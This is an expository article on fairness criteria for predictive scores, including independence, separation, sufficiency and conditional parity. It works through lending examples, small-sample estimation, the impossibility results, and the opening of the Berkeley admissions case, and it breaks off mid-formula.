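# Conditional independence as a fairness criterion, and how to estimate it for small groups

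## What it means for a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute

Two uncertain quantities are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds among cases with the same value of the third. For example, height and vocabulary are dependent across a whole town, where taller people tend to know more words because many of the shortest people are small children. Among people of the same age, height doesn't help predict vocabulary, so the two are independent given age.

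Statisticians and computer scientists use independence to define when a prediction is free of discrimination. Banks predict who will repay a loan, hospitals predict which patients will return within a month, and courts predict who will reoffend. The criterion requires such predictions to be independent of race, sex or another protected characteristic, either across the whole population or among people who are alike in some relevant respect. The debate over how to define fairness began decades before machine learning researchers took it up. It flourished in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, faded by the end of the 1970s, and revived around 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in a score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

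### Scores, outcomes and distributions

The running example is a lender deciding on loan applications. Each applicant has a protected attribute, A, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. A can also represent several characteristics at once by taking a separate value for each combination, such as "Black woman" or "white man" (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 2022). The outcome, Y, is what the lender wants to predict, which is whether the applicant repays (Y = 1) or defaults (Y = 0). The score, R, is the number a predictor gives the applicant, and the lender makes a yes-or-no decision by applying a cut-off to that score. A permitted variable, Z, is one on which the decision may legitimately depend, such as credit history.

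A distribution is a full account of how often each value occurs. For a score R, it gives the share of applicants who score 500 or less, the share who score 501 or less, and so on for every number r, written P(R ≤ r). A conditional distribution is the distribution among only some of the applicants. P(R ≤ r | A = a), where the bar reads "given", is the share of group a that scores r or less. P(R ≤ r | A = a, Z = z) is the share among members of group a who also have the value z of the permitted variable, such as women with a spotless credit history. A cell is the set of people in the same group who have the same value of whatever the analyst conditions on.

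### Four definitions

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria for predictors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to three short statements about A, R and Y, which they call independence, separation and sufficiency. A fourth criterion, conditional parity, also involves Z. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

Independence is the plainest:

R ⊥ A, that is, P(R ≤ r | A = a) is the same for every group a, at every r.

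For the lender, independence means that credit scores have the same distribution among women as among men. For a yes-or-no decision, it means equal approval rates, a condition also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace the condition's popularity in hiring to American federal guidelines of 1978 and their "four-fifths" rule of thumb. Under that rule, an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's.

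Independence has two well-known weaknesses. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving Black and white borrowers at the same rate, even if it selects the white borrowers carefully and the Black borrowers carelessly. Second, even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ, meaning that the share of people who have the outcome varies between groups. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) illustrate the second weakness with cannabis charges in Washington State, where the American Civil Liberties Union reported that an African American adult was 2.8 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanour charge. This disparity violates independence, but Ritov, Sun and Zhao argue that it cannot establish on its own that the police targeted African Americans, because the two groups might also differ in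 their rates of cannabis use.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi conclude that the origin of the differences between groups does not by itself determine whether independence is morally required. They offer two counterexamples to the natural rule of requiring independence exactly when those differences come from social injustice or faulty measurement.

Separation compares only people with the same outcome:

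A prediction R is independent of a protected attribute A given the outcome Y, written R ⊥ A | Y, if P(R ≤ r | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a, at every value r and for each outcome y.

A score is conditionally independent of sex given the outcome Y, here repayment or default, if women and men have the same distribution of scores both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal false positive and false negative rates, and the literature often calls it equalized odds. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion. However, the criterion depends on how Y is recorded. If the records of who defaulted reflect past mistreatment, equal scores among people with equal records are weak evidence of fairness.

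Separation can also give odd results in some ordinary settings. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) imagine loans whose interest rates are unrelated to race. High rates make repayment harder, and so do poor credit ratings, which are more common in one group. Members of that group who repaid are therefore more likely than other repayers to have had low rates. Because interest rates differ by race among repayers, a score based only on the interest rate satisfies independence but fails separation. They conclude that separation is harmful in most settings of interest. They also describe a setting where it works well, in which programmers are identified for a job advertisement from their visits to a programming website, and gender affects visits only by affecting who is a programmer.

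Sufficiency turns the comparison round and starts from the score:

The outcome Y is independent of the protected attribute A given the score R, written Y ⊥ A | R, when P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group a at every score r.

Under sufficiency, the same share of women and of men who score 700 repay. Calibration within each group also requires the score to be the correct probability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that 0.7 then means a 70 per cent chance "whoever carries it". Barocas et al. note that ordinary training often achieves approximate sufficiency without being designed to. But when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both sufficiency and separation.

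Conditional parity compares people who share a permitted variable:

A prediction R is conditionally independent of a protected attribute A given variables Z, written R ⊥ A | Z, if among people with the same value of Z, R has the same distribution in every group defined by A. That is, P(R ≤ r | A = a, Z = z) is the same for every a, at every r and every z.

A credit score is independent of sex given credit history if, among applicants with the same credit history, women and men have the same distribution of scores. Ritov and colleagues motivate this idea with the example of a woman who complains that her consulting firm treats her worse than men in the same position. By comparing herself with those men, she accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff, and objects to differences by sex given position.

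Conditional independence given Z includes two other fairness criteria as special cases. It becomes independence when Z is empty and separation when Z is the outcome Y. Sufficiency is not a special case, because it constrains the distribution of the outcome and not that of the score. Deciding what may go into Z is a value judgment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the legal question of whether an employer or lender can justify a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage.

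### Equal averages, unequal chances

Independence requires that "no aspect of the distribution" of the score depend on the attribute (Baer, Gilbert and Wells). Many audits check only whether the groups' average scores match, or whether their approval rates match at the current cut-off.

Suppose a lender scores two groups, Greens and Blues, from 0 to 100. Every Green scores 50. Half the Blues score 20 and the other half score 80. Both groups average 50, so comparing averages shows no difference between them. But if the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60, it approves no Greens and half the Blues. If it lowers the cut-off to 40, it approves every Green and still half the Blues.

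| Cut-off | Greens approved | Blues approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 50% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% |

P(R ≤ r | Green) is 0 for every r below 50 and 1 from there on. P(R ≤ r | Blue) is 0 below 20, one half from 20 up to 80, and 1 from 80. Independence requires the two functions to be equal at every r, but they differ from 20 up to 80. An auditor who checked only a cut-off of 10 or 90 would find parity and miss this difference.

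*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring the size of a violation by drawing the cut-off at random from the whole scale and averaging the absolute gap in approval rates. For Greens and Blues the gap is one half over 60 of the 100 points and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.3. The paper proves that this average equals the area between the two groups' cumulative curves when the scale runs from 0 to 1. It also equals the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other's distribution. Here each Blue has to move 30 points, or 0.3 of the scale. The measure is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas a difference in averages can be zero even when they differ.

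Something like the invented example of the Greens and Blues also occurs in trained models. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained a neural network on American employment data with a penalty for any difference between the average scores of men and women. The averages came out almost the same, but the distributions still differed, and so did the shares of men and women above many of the possible cut-offs. This is roughly what one should expect, because a penalty on the difference in averages gives training no particular reason to remove other differences.

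Matching approval rates at a single cut-off does not guarantee independence either. In a four-person example from the same paper, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 approves one person from each group, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves only one person, from the second group. Cut-offs do change in practice, as Han and colleagues point out. A college with fewer places this year has to raise its cut-off.

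Ritov, Sun and Zhao observe that if a score R fully satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from R alone. Any cut-off or set of price bands based only on R will therefore treat the groups alike within each value of Z. This is no longer guaranteed if the lender sets different cut-offs for different groups, because the decision then depends on A as well as R.

The conditional criteria require more comparisons. Conditional parity fails if Greens and Blues match in every band of credit history except one. Each comparison for sufficiency is simpler, because a single number describes the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome. But sufficiency needs that number for each group at each score, since equal outcome rates at a score of 700 are no evidence of equal rates at 600.

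### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Withholding A from the predictor, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee independence. Other inputs, called proxies, can still carry information about A.

Suppose the lender scores people only by postcode, giving 70 to everyone in the north of a city and 40 to everyone in the south. If 80 per cent of Greens and 30 per cent of Blues live in the north, then with a cut-off of 60 the lender approves 80 per cent of Greens and 30 per cent of Blues, without ever looking at anyone's group. There is a similar dispute over American car insurance. Insurers have long charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more, citing a higher risk of accidents there. Consumer advocates suspect this is a way round the laws against discriminatory pricing, since zip code is a good guide to race in segregated areas.

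Many weak proxies are harder to spot than a single strong one. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated with being female, but far too weakly to classify anyone by gender. A browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately. With enough of them, a predictor trained without the attribute can compute essentially the same function as one trained with it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that inputs that reveal group membership are often also relevant to the lender's decision, so removing them makes the predictions less accurate.

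How much a proxy reveals also depends on the size of the group. Sharma (2026), an employee of the American lender Upstart, shows this with Bayes's rule in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Suppose members of a group are 19 times as likely as other people to live in a certain postcode. If the group makes up half the population, 95 per cent of the postcode's residents belong to it. If the group makes up 3 per cent, only 37 per cent do. Suppose a compliance office flags an input only when some value of it points to one group with 95 per cent certainty. For this postcode to meet that threshold, members of the smaller group would have to be about 614 times as likely as other people to live there, rather than 19 times.

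A proxy makes dependence possible but not certain. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) removed the gender field from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained models to predict gender from the remaining data. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, the best model could tell which was which 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is a modest effect, and much of it came from age and marital status. The credit models' decisions were close to parity between men and women. The paper interprets these two findings together as hidden bias that standard audits miss, which seems premature. Gender can be predictable from the inputs without the scores depending on it, and the scores can still differ between men and women when decisions are close to parity, as the Greens and Blues illustrate. Testing for dependence requires comparing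 the distributions of the scores for men and women.

That comparison requires the protected attribute A, and any attempt to achieve independence usually does too. Baer, Gilbert and Wells consider credit ratings that differ between races only in their average. If a lender subtracts the average for each applicant's race from that applicant's rating, the results have the same distribution in every group. The lender can build an independent score from them, but only by using race explicitly. If the original ratings understated one group's ability to repay, the subtraction removes a bias. If they predicted repayment equally well for everyone, it deliberately favors the group with the lower average. Many lenders cannot do this subtraction directly because they rarely hold data on race. They have to guess it from surnames and addresses, which adds error.

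### Estimating a rate from a few people

The definitions above concern whole populations, but an auditor has only a sample. The auditor estimates P(R ≤ r | A = a, Z = z) by the share of sampled people with A = a and Z = z who score r or less. This share is a sample rate, like an approval rate, so the same arithmetic applies to both.

Samples shrink quickly as the data is divided by more attributes. Four racial categories, two sexes and five age bands make 40 groups, and five bands of credit history turn these into 200 cells. Ten thousand applicants would average 50 per cell, but they are not evenly distributed, and the rarer combinations may have a handful of members or none. Grazioso and colleagues note that many groups defined by several attributes are too small for reliable estimates. Dividing the data more finely eventually defeats the purpose, as Sharma's limiting case for proxies shows.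 If every slice of the data holds one record, some slice will always consist entirely of group members, so every input looks like a perfect proxy.

The standard error measures how far a sample rate typically strays from the true rate. For a true rate p and a sample of n people drawn at random, it is

√(p(1−p)/n).

If the true approval rate is one half, the standard error of an estimate from 10 people is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. With 1,000 people it is about 0.016, so a sample 100 times as large has one tenth the standard error.

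The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the sample rate to 1.96 above, with the standard error calculated from the sample rate because the true rate, p, is unknown. Five approvals out of ten give an interval from 19 to 81 per cent, while 500 out of 1,000 give one from 47 to 53 per cent. The "95 per cent" means that if we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

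When an auditor compares a group of 10 with a group of 1,000, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is still about 0.16. Nearly all of it comes from the group of ten, so collecting more data on the large group would barely reduce it. The formula for a single group's standard error also breaks down when the sample rate is 0 or 1. If the lender turns down all ten applicants from a group, the sample approval rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, as if the auditor knew for certain that the lender never approves anyone from that group. Yet if the true approval rate were 20 per cent, the lender would still turn down all ten about one time in nine.

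Bayesian statistics supplements scarce data with other information. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of the unknown rate are plausible before the data come in. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. Suppose the prior has an average approval rate of 60 per cent and counts as much as 20 imaginary applicants, 12 of them successful. If 3 of 10 real applicants succeed, the average of the posterior is (12 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 50 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 succeed, it is 312/1,020, or about 31 per cent. The small group's estimate depends heavily on the prior, so the source of the prior matters. Hierarchical models take it from the other groups in the data, a practice called partial pooling.

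## Credit scores and why equal averages are not enough

Even with plenty of data, a score can pass the obvious checks for independence and still fail the criterion. American credit scores are a good example. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds as a fairness criterion and used 301,536 scores from 2003 to work out what it would cost a lender.

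The scores come from the credit bureau TransUnion and run from 300 to 850. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and as repayers otherwise. They sorted people into four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. For each group they had the number of people, the score distribution and a repayment curve, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a), which gives the share of people at each score who repay. These are enough to calculate the distribution of scores among repayers, because multiplying the number of people at each score by the repayment rate there gives the number of repayers with that score.

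Credit score distributions differ greatly by race. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans, a gap of 98 points. The medians were 743 and 604, a gap of 139 points, so the averages understate the gap between typical members of the two groups.

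### Five lending policies

A score of 620 is a common cut-off for loans on good terms and corresponds to a default rate of 18 per cent in the 2003 data. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender who breaks even at that rate, so that lending to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a repayer. They look for the most profitable policy under five rules. One, equal opportunity, is a weaker form of equalized odds. It requires P(approved | A = a, Y = 1), the approval rate among repayers, to be the same in every group, but allows the approval rate among defaulters to differ between groups.

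| Policy | What is equal across groups | How the lender finds the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Repayment rate right at the cut-off | In each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| One cut-off for all | The cut-off | The score at which 82% of all people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among repayers | One per group, at the most profitable common rate | 92.8% |
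| Equalized odds | Approval rates among repayers and among defaulters | Two per group, with random decisions between them | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | Approval rate among all applicants | One per group, at the most profitable common rate | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing, but it leaves Black applicants who would repay much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would repay. Maximizing profit has the same effect. Requiring equal selection rates reverses it, so that Black applicants who would repay qualify more easily than their counterparts in other groups. Equal opportunity removes the difference among applicants who would repay, and costs the lender less than a quarter as much as equal selection rates.

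Equalized odds costs the lender over twice as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts repayment best for white applicants. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default, but equalized odds doesn't, because they would then be approved less often than other applicants who would default.

The profit figures depend on counting a default on any account. The chance of default on a particular new loan was far lower at the same score, about 2 per cent, and Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it separates the policies more clearly. The ranking of the policies is therefore more informative than the exact percentages. American lenders also cannot use most of the policies, because only the single cut-off works without knowing an applicant's race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues,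 2025), an audit of about 80,000 loans, explains that lending algorithms in the US leave out race and gender to comply with fair-lending law.

### Correcting a score after training

Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which leaves the score as it is and changes only the decisions based on it. The lender needs the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes in past data to choose the cut-offs, but needs only a new applicant's score and group to make a decision.

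A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of defaulters the lender approves on the horizontal axis against the share of repayers it approves on the vertical axis, with one point for each cut-off. As the cut-off falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the curve runs from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. The curve passes through the top left corner if the score separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, and follows the diagonal if the score is no better than chance.

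Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to be at the same height. One cut-off per group is enough to achieve this, because every curve climbs from 0 to 1. Equalized odds requires the groups to share a single point, which may be impossible with ordinary cut-offs. If one group's curve lies above another's all the way along, the two meet only where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

A lender can get round this by making some decisions at random. Suppose a score is less accurate for Blues than for Greens, and the Blue cut-off approves 60 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters. A Green cut-off that approves 20 per cent of defaulters would approve 75 per cent of repayers, which is more than for Blues. Suppose also that a strict Green cut-off would approve 50 per cent of repayers and 10 per cent of defaulters, and a lenient one would approve 90 and 50 per cent. The lender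 can apply the strict cut-off to a random three quarters of Greens and the lenient one to the rest. It then approves 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60 per cent of repaying Greens and 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 per cent of defaulting Greens, the same as for Blues. A Green who scores between the two cut-offs has a one in four chance of getting a loan.

Mixing two cut-offs in this way can produce any point on the straight line between them, so the lender can reach the whole area between a group's curve and the diagonal. Equalized odds limits the lender to the area that lies under every group's curve. The best policies are on the upper edge of that area, which follows the lowest curve at each point. In the example, the lender achieves equality by turning away Greens who would have repaid, and the Blues who would repay are no better off.

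Post-processing yields the best possible equalized-odds policy if the original score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the group. But it can do very badly if the original predictor has already discarded information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues construct cases like this one in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017). Half the applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 95 per cent of the time, and another input, independent of group given the outcome, matches it 90 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no predictor trained only to avoid errors will use the group and ignore the other input. Post-processing can then do no better than random guessing, even though a predictor based on the other input alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

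### Measuring the gap over a whole distribution

For a score to satisfy separation, as Woodworth and colleagues stress, the groups' rates have to match at every cut-off. Suppose repaying Greens and Blues have only four different scores:

| Score | Repaying Greens | Repaying Blues |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 10% | 25% |
| 600 | 20% | 5% |
| 660 | 40% | 25% |
| 700 | 30% | 45% |

Greens and Blues who repay their loans have the same average credit score, 650, and at the current cut-off of 620 the lender approves 70 per cent of each group. Repaying Blues would do worse than repaying Greens under a more lenient cut-off and better under a stricter one. At 580, the lender would approve 90 per cent of repaying Greens and 75 per cent of repaying Blues. At 680, it would approve 30 per cent of repaying Greens and 45 per cent of repaying Blues. An auditor who checked only the averages and the current approval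 rates would miss these differences.

The largest gap between two cumulative curves, here 0.15, is called the Kolmogorov distance. To measure how far a score departs from separation, one can take the larger of this distance among repayers and among defaulters. Hardt and colleagues use the same distance to compare an imperfect score with the best possible one within each combination of group and outcome. They prove that if no error costs more than 1, post-processing the imperfect score adds at most 2√2 times that distance to the lender's average loss.

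Total variation distance is stricter. It adds up the absolute differences at every score and halves the total, which gives (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.30. This is the largest difference between the groups' shares in any set of scores, including sets that no single cut-off can pick out. Here the set is 600 and 660, which contains 60 per cent of repaying Greens but only 30 per cent of repaying Blues. This difference matters if, say, a lender markets expensive loans to people in the middle of the scale. In the earlier example, where every Green scores 50 and the Blues score 20 or 80, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.5, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the groups have no score in common.

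Total variation is also harder to estimate. Two samples of ten people on a scale from 300 to 850 will usually share few scores or none, so the distance between the samples is usually close to 1 even if the populations are identical. Analysts can reduce the problem by grouping scores into bands, but then the estimate depends on which bands they choose.

Comparing the shapes of ROC curves isn't enough to establish separation either. If someone added 20 points to every Blue's score, the Blues' ROC curve would stay the same, because their order wouldn't change, but it would be easier for Blues to reach any cut-off they share with the Greens. Hardt and colleagues therefore distinguish curves that merely match from curves that agree at each cut-off, as separation requires.

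### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Separation compares people with the same outcome, and sufficiency compares people with the same score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the two with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. She applied it to scores for reoffending. For loans it reads

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × T,

where p is the group's base rate of repayment, v is the share of approved applicants who repay, T is the share of repayers the lender approves, and F is the share of defaulters it approves. If v and T are the same in two groups but p differs, F has to differ too, unless v is 1 or T is 0.

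Suppose 800 of 1,000 Greens and 500 of 1,000 Blues would repay a loan. In each group, the lender approves 90 per cent of those who would repay, and 90 per cent of those it approves repay.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 of 800 | 450 of 500 |
| All applicants approved | 800 | 500 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 10% |

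Equalized odds fails because a defaulting Green is four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulting Blue. The lender could fix this by approving 40 per cent of defaulting Blues, or 200 people. But then 450 of the 650 approved Blues (69 per cent) would repay, compared with 90 per cent of approved Greens, so approved applicants in the two groups would no longer be equally likely to repay.

This covers only a single cut-off, and Chouldechova points out that a score can satisfy sufficiency at every value while v still differs between groups at a given cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the result for whole scores. They ask for less than separation, namely that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. Call these averages y and x. They also require calibration, meaning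 that each score is the correct probability of repayment, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. A group's average score therefore equals its base rate p, which gives

(1 − p)x + py = p.

For the Greens this is 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8, and for the Blues it is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter must score 0 and every repayer 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which is fair on all counts but doesn't distinguish between applicants.

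The result extends to sufficiency, because one can replace each score with the repayment rate at that score. Under sufficiency this rate is the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated, and it still satisfies separation if the old one did. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help either, since Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all of them only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's judgment as well as to an algorithm.

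Actual credit scores violate both criteria, in opposite directions, although the theorem allows a score to satisfy one of them. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black, 47 per cent of white and 39 per cent of Asian borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. The scores are therefore too high for Black borrowers by the standard of sufficiency. But among people who did not fall behind in those four years, Black borrowers had scored 71 points lower on average than white borrowers, so their scores are too low by the standard of separation.

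Some of the 71-point gap reflects earlier late payments. Among people with no late payment at any time from 1997 to 2020, the gap in 2012 scores was about 13 points. It is wider among young people, who have had less time to build a record. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* puts it at more than 30 points among 25-year-olds with spotless records. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the only way to remove both biases is to narrow the differences in repayment. By the age of 25, 69 per cent of Black adults and 31 per cent of white adults already have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report.

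### Can parity harm the groups it protects?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think equal selection rates and equal error rates are poor goals, so the incompatibility does not much trouble them. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that helps, and apply one cut-off to everyone, set where the benefits of the decision equal its costs. When groups differ in how risk is distributed, a single cut-off produces different error rates, a problem economists call infra-marginality. To equalise the rates, the decision-maker has to move at least one group's cut-off away from its best value.

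A longer article with the same title by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) illustrates this with diabetes. About 11 per cent of Asian and 9 per cent of white Americans have the disease, and one proposal is to screen everybody whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent. Under that rule doctors would screen 81 per cent of Asian and 69 per cent of white Americans. To screen 75 per cent of each, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 per cent for white Americans. Some Asian patients at fairly high risk would then miss a test they need, and some white patients at low risk would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal selection rates or equal false positive rates.

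This argument carries over only partly to loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lower cut-off can hurt the people it lets in, because borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to borrow later. Equal selection rates do carry this risk. But in the diabetes example, the cut-off is based on the patient's own interest, and there are enough tests for everyone. A lender bases its cut-off on its profit, so an applicant just below the line might well be better off with the loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that the best cut-off for a bank may not be the best for society, and that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The profit shares in the table above measure only how each policy affects the lender, so they leave out its effects on applicants.

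Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by the incentives it creates. Without it, a for-profit lender has little reason to learn to tell good risks from bad in a small group, which harms the members who would repay. Under equalized odds, the lender's policy can be no better than the ROC curve of the least accurately predicted group allows. Poor prediction in any group, however small, therefore costs the lender money, and it can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

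Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates are weak evidence of poor prediction. In bail data from Broward County, Florida, a model's risk estimates were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. When the model compared a random defendant who reoffended with one who didn't, it rated the first as riskier 76 per cent of the time if both were Black and 75 per cent if both were white. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the rates by making the model worse at distinguishing higher-risk Black defendants from lower-risk ones, which reduced the 76 per cent to 57 per cent.

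This is a serious problem for a rule that equalises only false positive rates, but less so for equalized odds, which also requires the model to catch the same share of reoffenders in each group. Blurring the scores lowers that share among Black defendants, so the model would still violate equalized odds. Worse predictions never help under equalized odds, because they can only lower the ROC curve that limits every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right, though, that an error gap on its own doesn't show whether the predictor or the base rates are responsible.

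Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce the same joint distribution of score, group and outcome. In one, the score uses something like the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second much less so, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as grounds for investigation, not as proof of unfairness.

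### Enforcing the criterion on a sample

The credit study assumes that the lender knows the true distributions. This is a reasonable simplification with hundreds of thousands of people and four groups, but most lenders have to impose the criterion on a sample and hope it holds for new applicants.

Woodworth and colleagues show that requiring exact equality in the sample is too strict, so one has to allow some gap between the groups. Suppose two Greens and three Blues in the sample repaid. The approval rate among these Greens can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and among these Blues 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the lender approves all five or none of them. If two Greens and three Blues also defaulted, the only yes-or-no predictors that satisfy equalized odds exactly are those that approve everybody, approve nobody, are always right or are always wrong.

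The next question is how far the gap in the sample can be from the gap among new people. Let m be the number of people one would expect in the smallest cell of group and outcome. For a predictor chosen without looking at the sample, Woodworth and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the two gaps differ by no more than

2√(log(16/δ)/m),

provided m is not too small. For 95 per cent confidence this comes to about 4.8/√m. Take 100,000 applicants, 2 per cent of whom belong to a certain group, and suppose that a fifth of that group default. The smallest cell then has about 400 people, and the bound is 0.24. A lender that finds no gap at all in this sample can be sure only that the true gap is below 24 percentage points. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual error is a good deal smaller, since the standard error of a rate among 400 people is at most 2.5 points. But both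 shrink only with the square root of the cell's size.

Training makes the problem worse, because a learning algorithm that searches many predictors for an accurate one with a small gap in the sample may pick one whose gap is small by luck. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the gap among new people can grow with the number of predictors searched. Their remedy is for the lender to train on half the data with a loose limit on the gap, then use the other half to post-process the result. With two groups, post-processing adjusts only four probabilities, so the gap is less likely to look small by luck. The final gap depends on the smallest cell, not on how complicated the predictor is. The number of people this method needs is of the same order as the number needed just to detect a gap of that size.

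Finding the best predictor under these constraints is also computationally intractable in general, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest a weaker condition that involves only the correlations between score, group and outcome. A linear predictor can meet it easily. If all the variables are jointly normal, the condition is equivalent to separation for linear predictors. Otherwise it has the same weakness as equal averages, since the correlations can satisfy the condition while the distributions differ.

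Later work found a further limit for lenders that learn as applicants arrive. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (2018) considers a decision-maker who combines several predictors that each satisfy equalized odds. No method of combining them can guarantee that the result both satisfies equalized odds and does about as well as the best single predictor would have. If the requirement is only that the overall error rate be the same in every group, running a separate learning algorithm for each group makes a guarantee possible.

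## Graduate admissions at Berkeley and the choice of what to condition on

A university cannot check separation in its admissions, because it never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. It can still compare applicants who share something it knows, such as the department they applied to. The best-known example of this comparison, called conditional parity, is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women.

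In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, all at Berkeley, looked for the source of the gap between men's and women's admission rates. They had 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. At the overall admission rate of 41 per cent, Berkeley would have admitted 1,771 women. It admitted 1,494, and a shortfall of 277 would almost never occur by chance.

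Admission decisions rest mainly with each department's faculty, so Bickel and colleagues examined all 101 departments. Sixteen allowed no comparison, because they had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, by a total of 26. Here "significantly" means that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. Six departments admitted significantly fewer men than expected, by a total of 64. These departments therefore could not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

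Even these ten departments are weaker evidence than they look, because a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about four of 85 unbiased departments by chance. The result in the department that looked worst for women would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000, but the probability that at least one of 85 departments would look that bad is 1 − (1 − 0.00069)^85, or about 5.7 per cent.

### Why the gap disappears within departments

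Women and men applied to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2 per cent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. They also tended to choose departments that were hard to get into. Across the 85 departments, the correlation between the admission rate and the share of men among the applicants was 0.56.

A group's overall admission rate is an average of its rates in each department, weighted by where its members apply:

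P(admitted | woman) = Σ P(admitted | woman, department z) × P(department z | woman).

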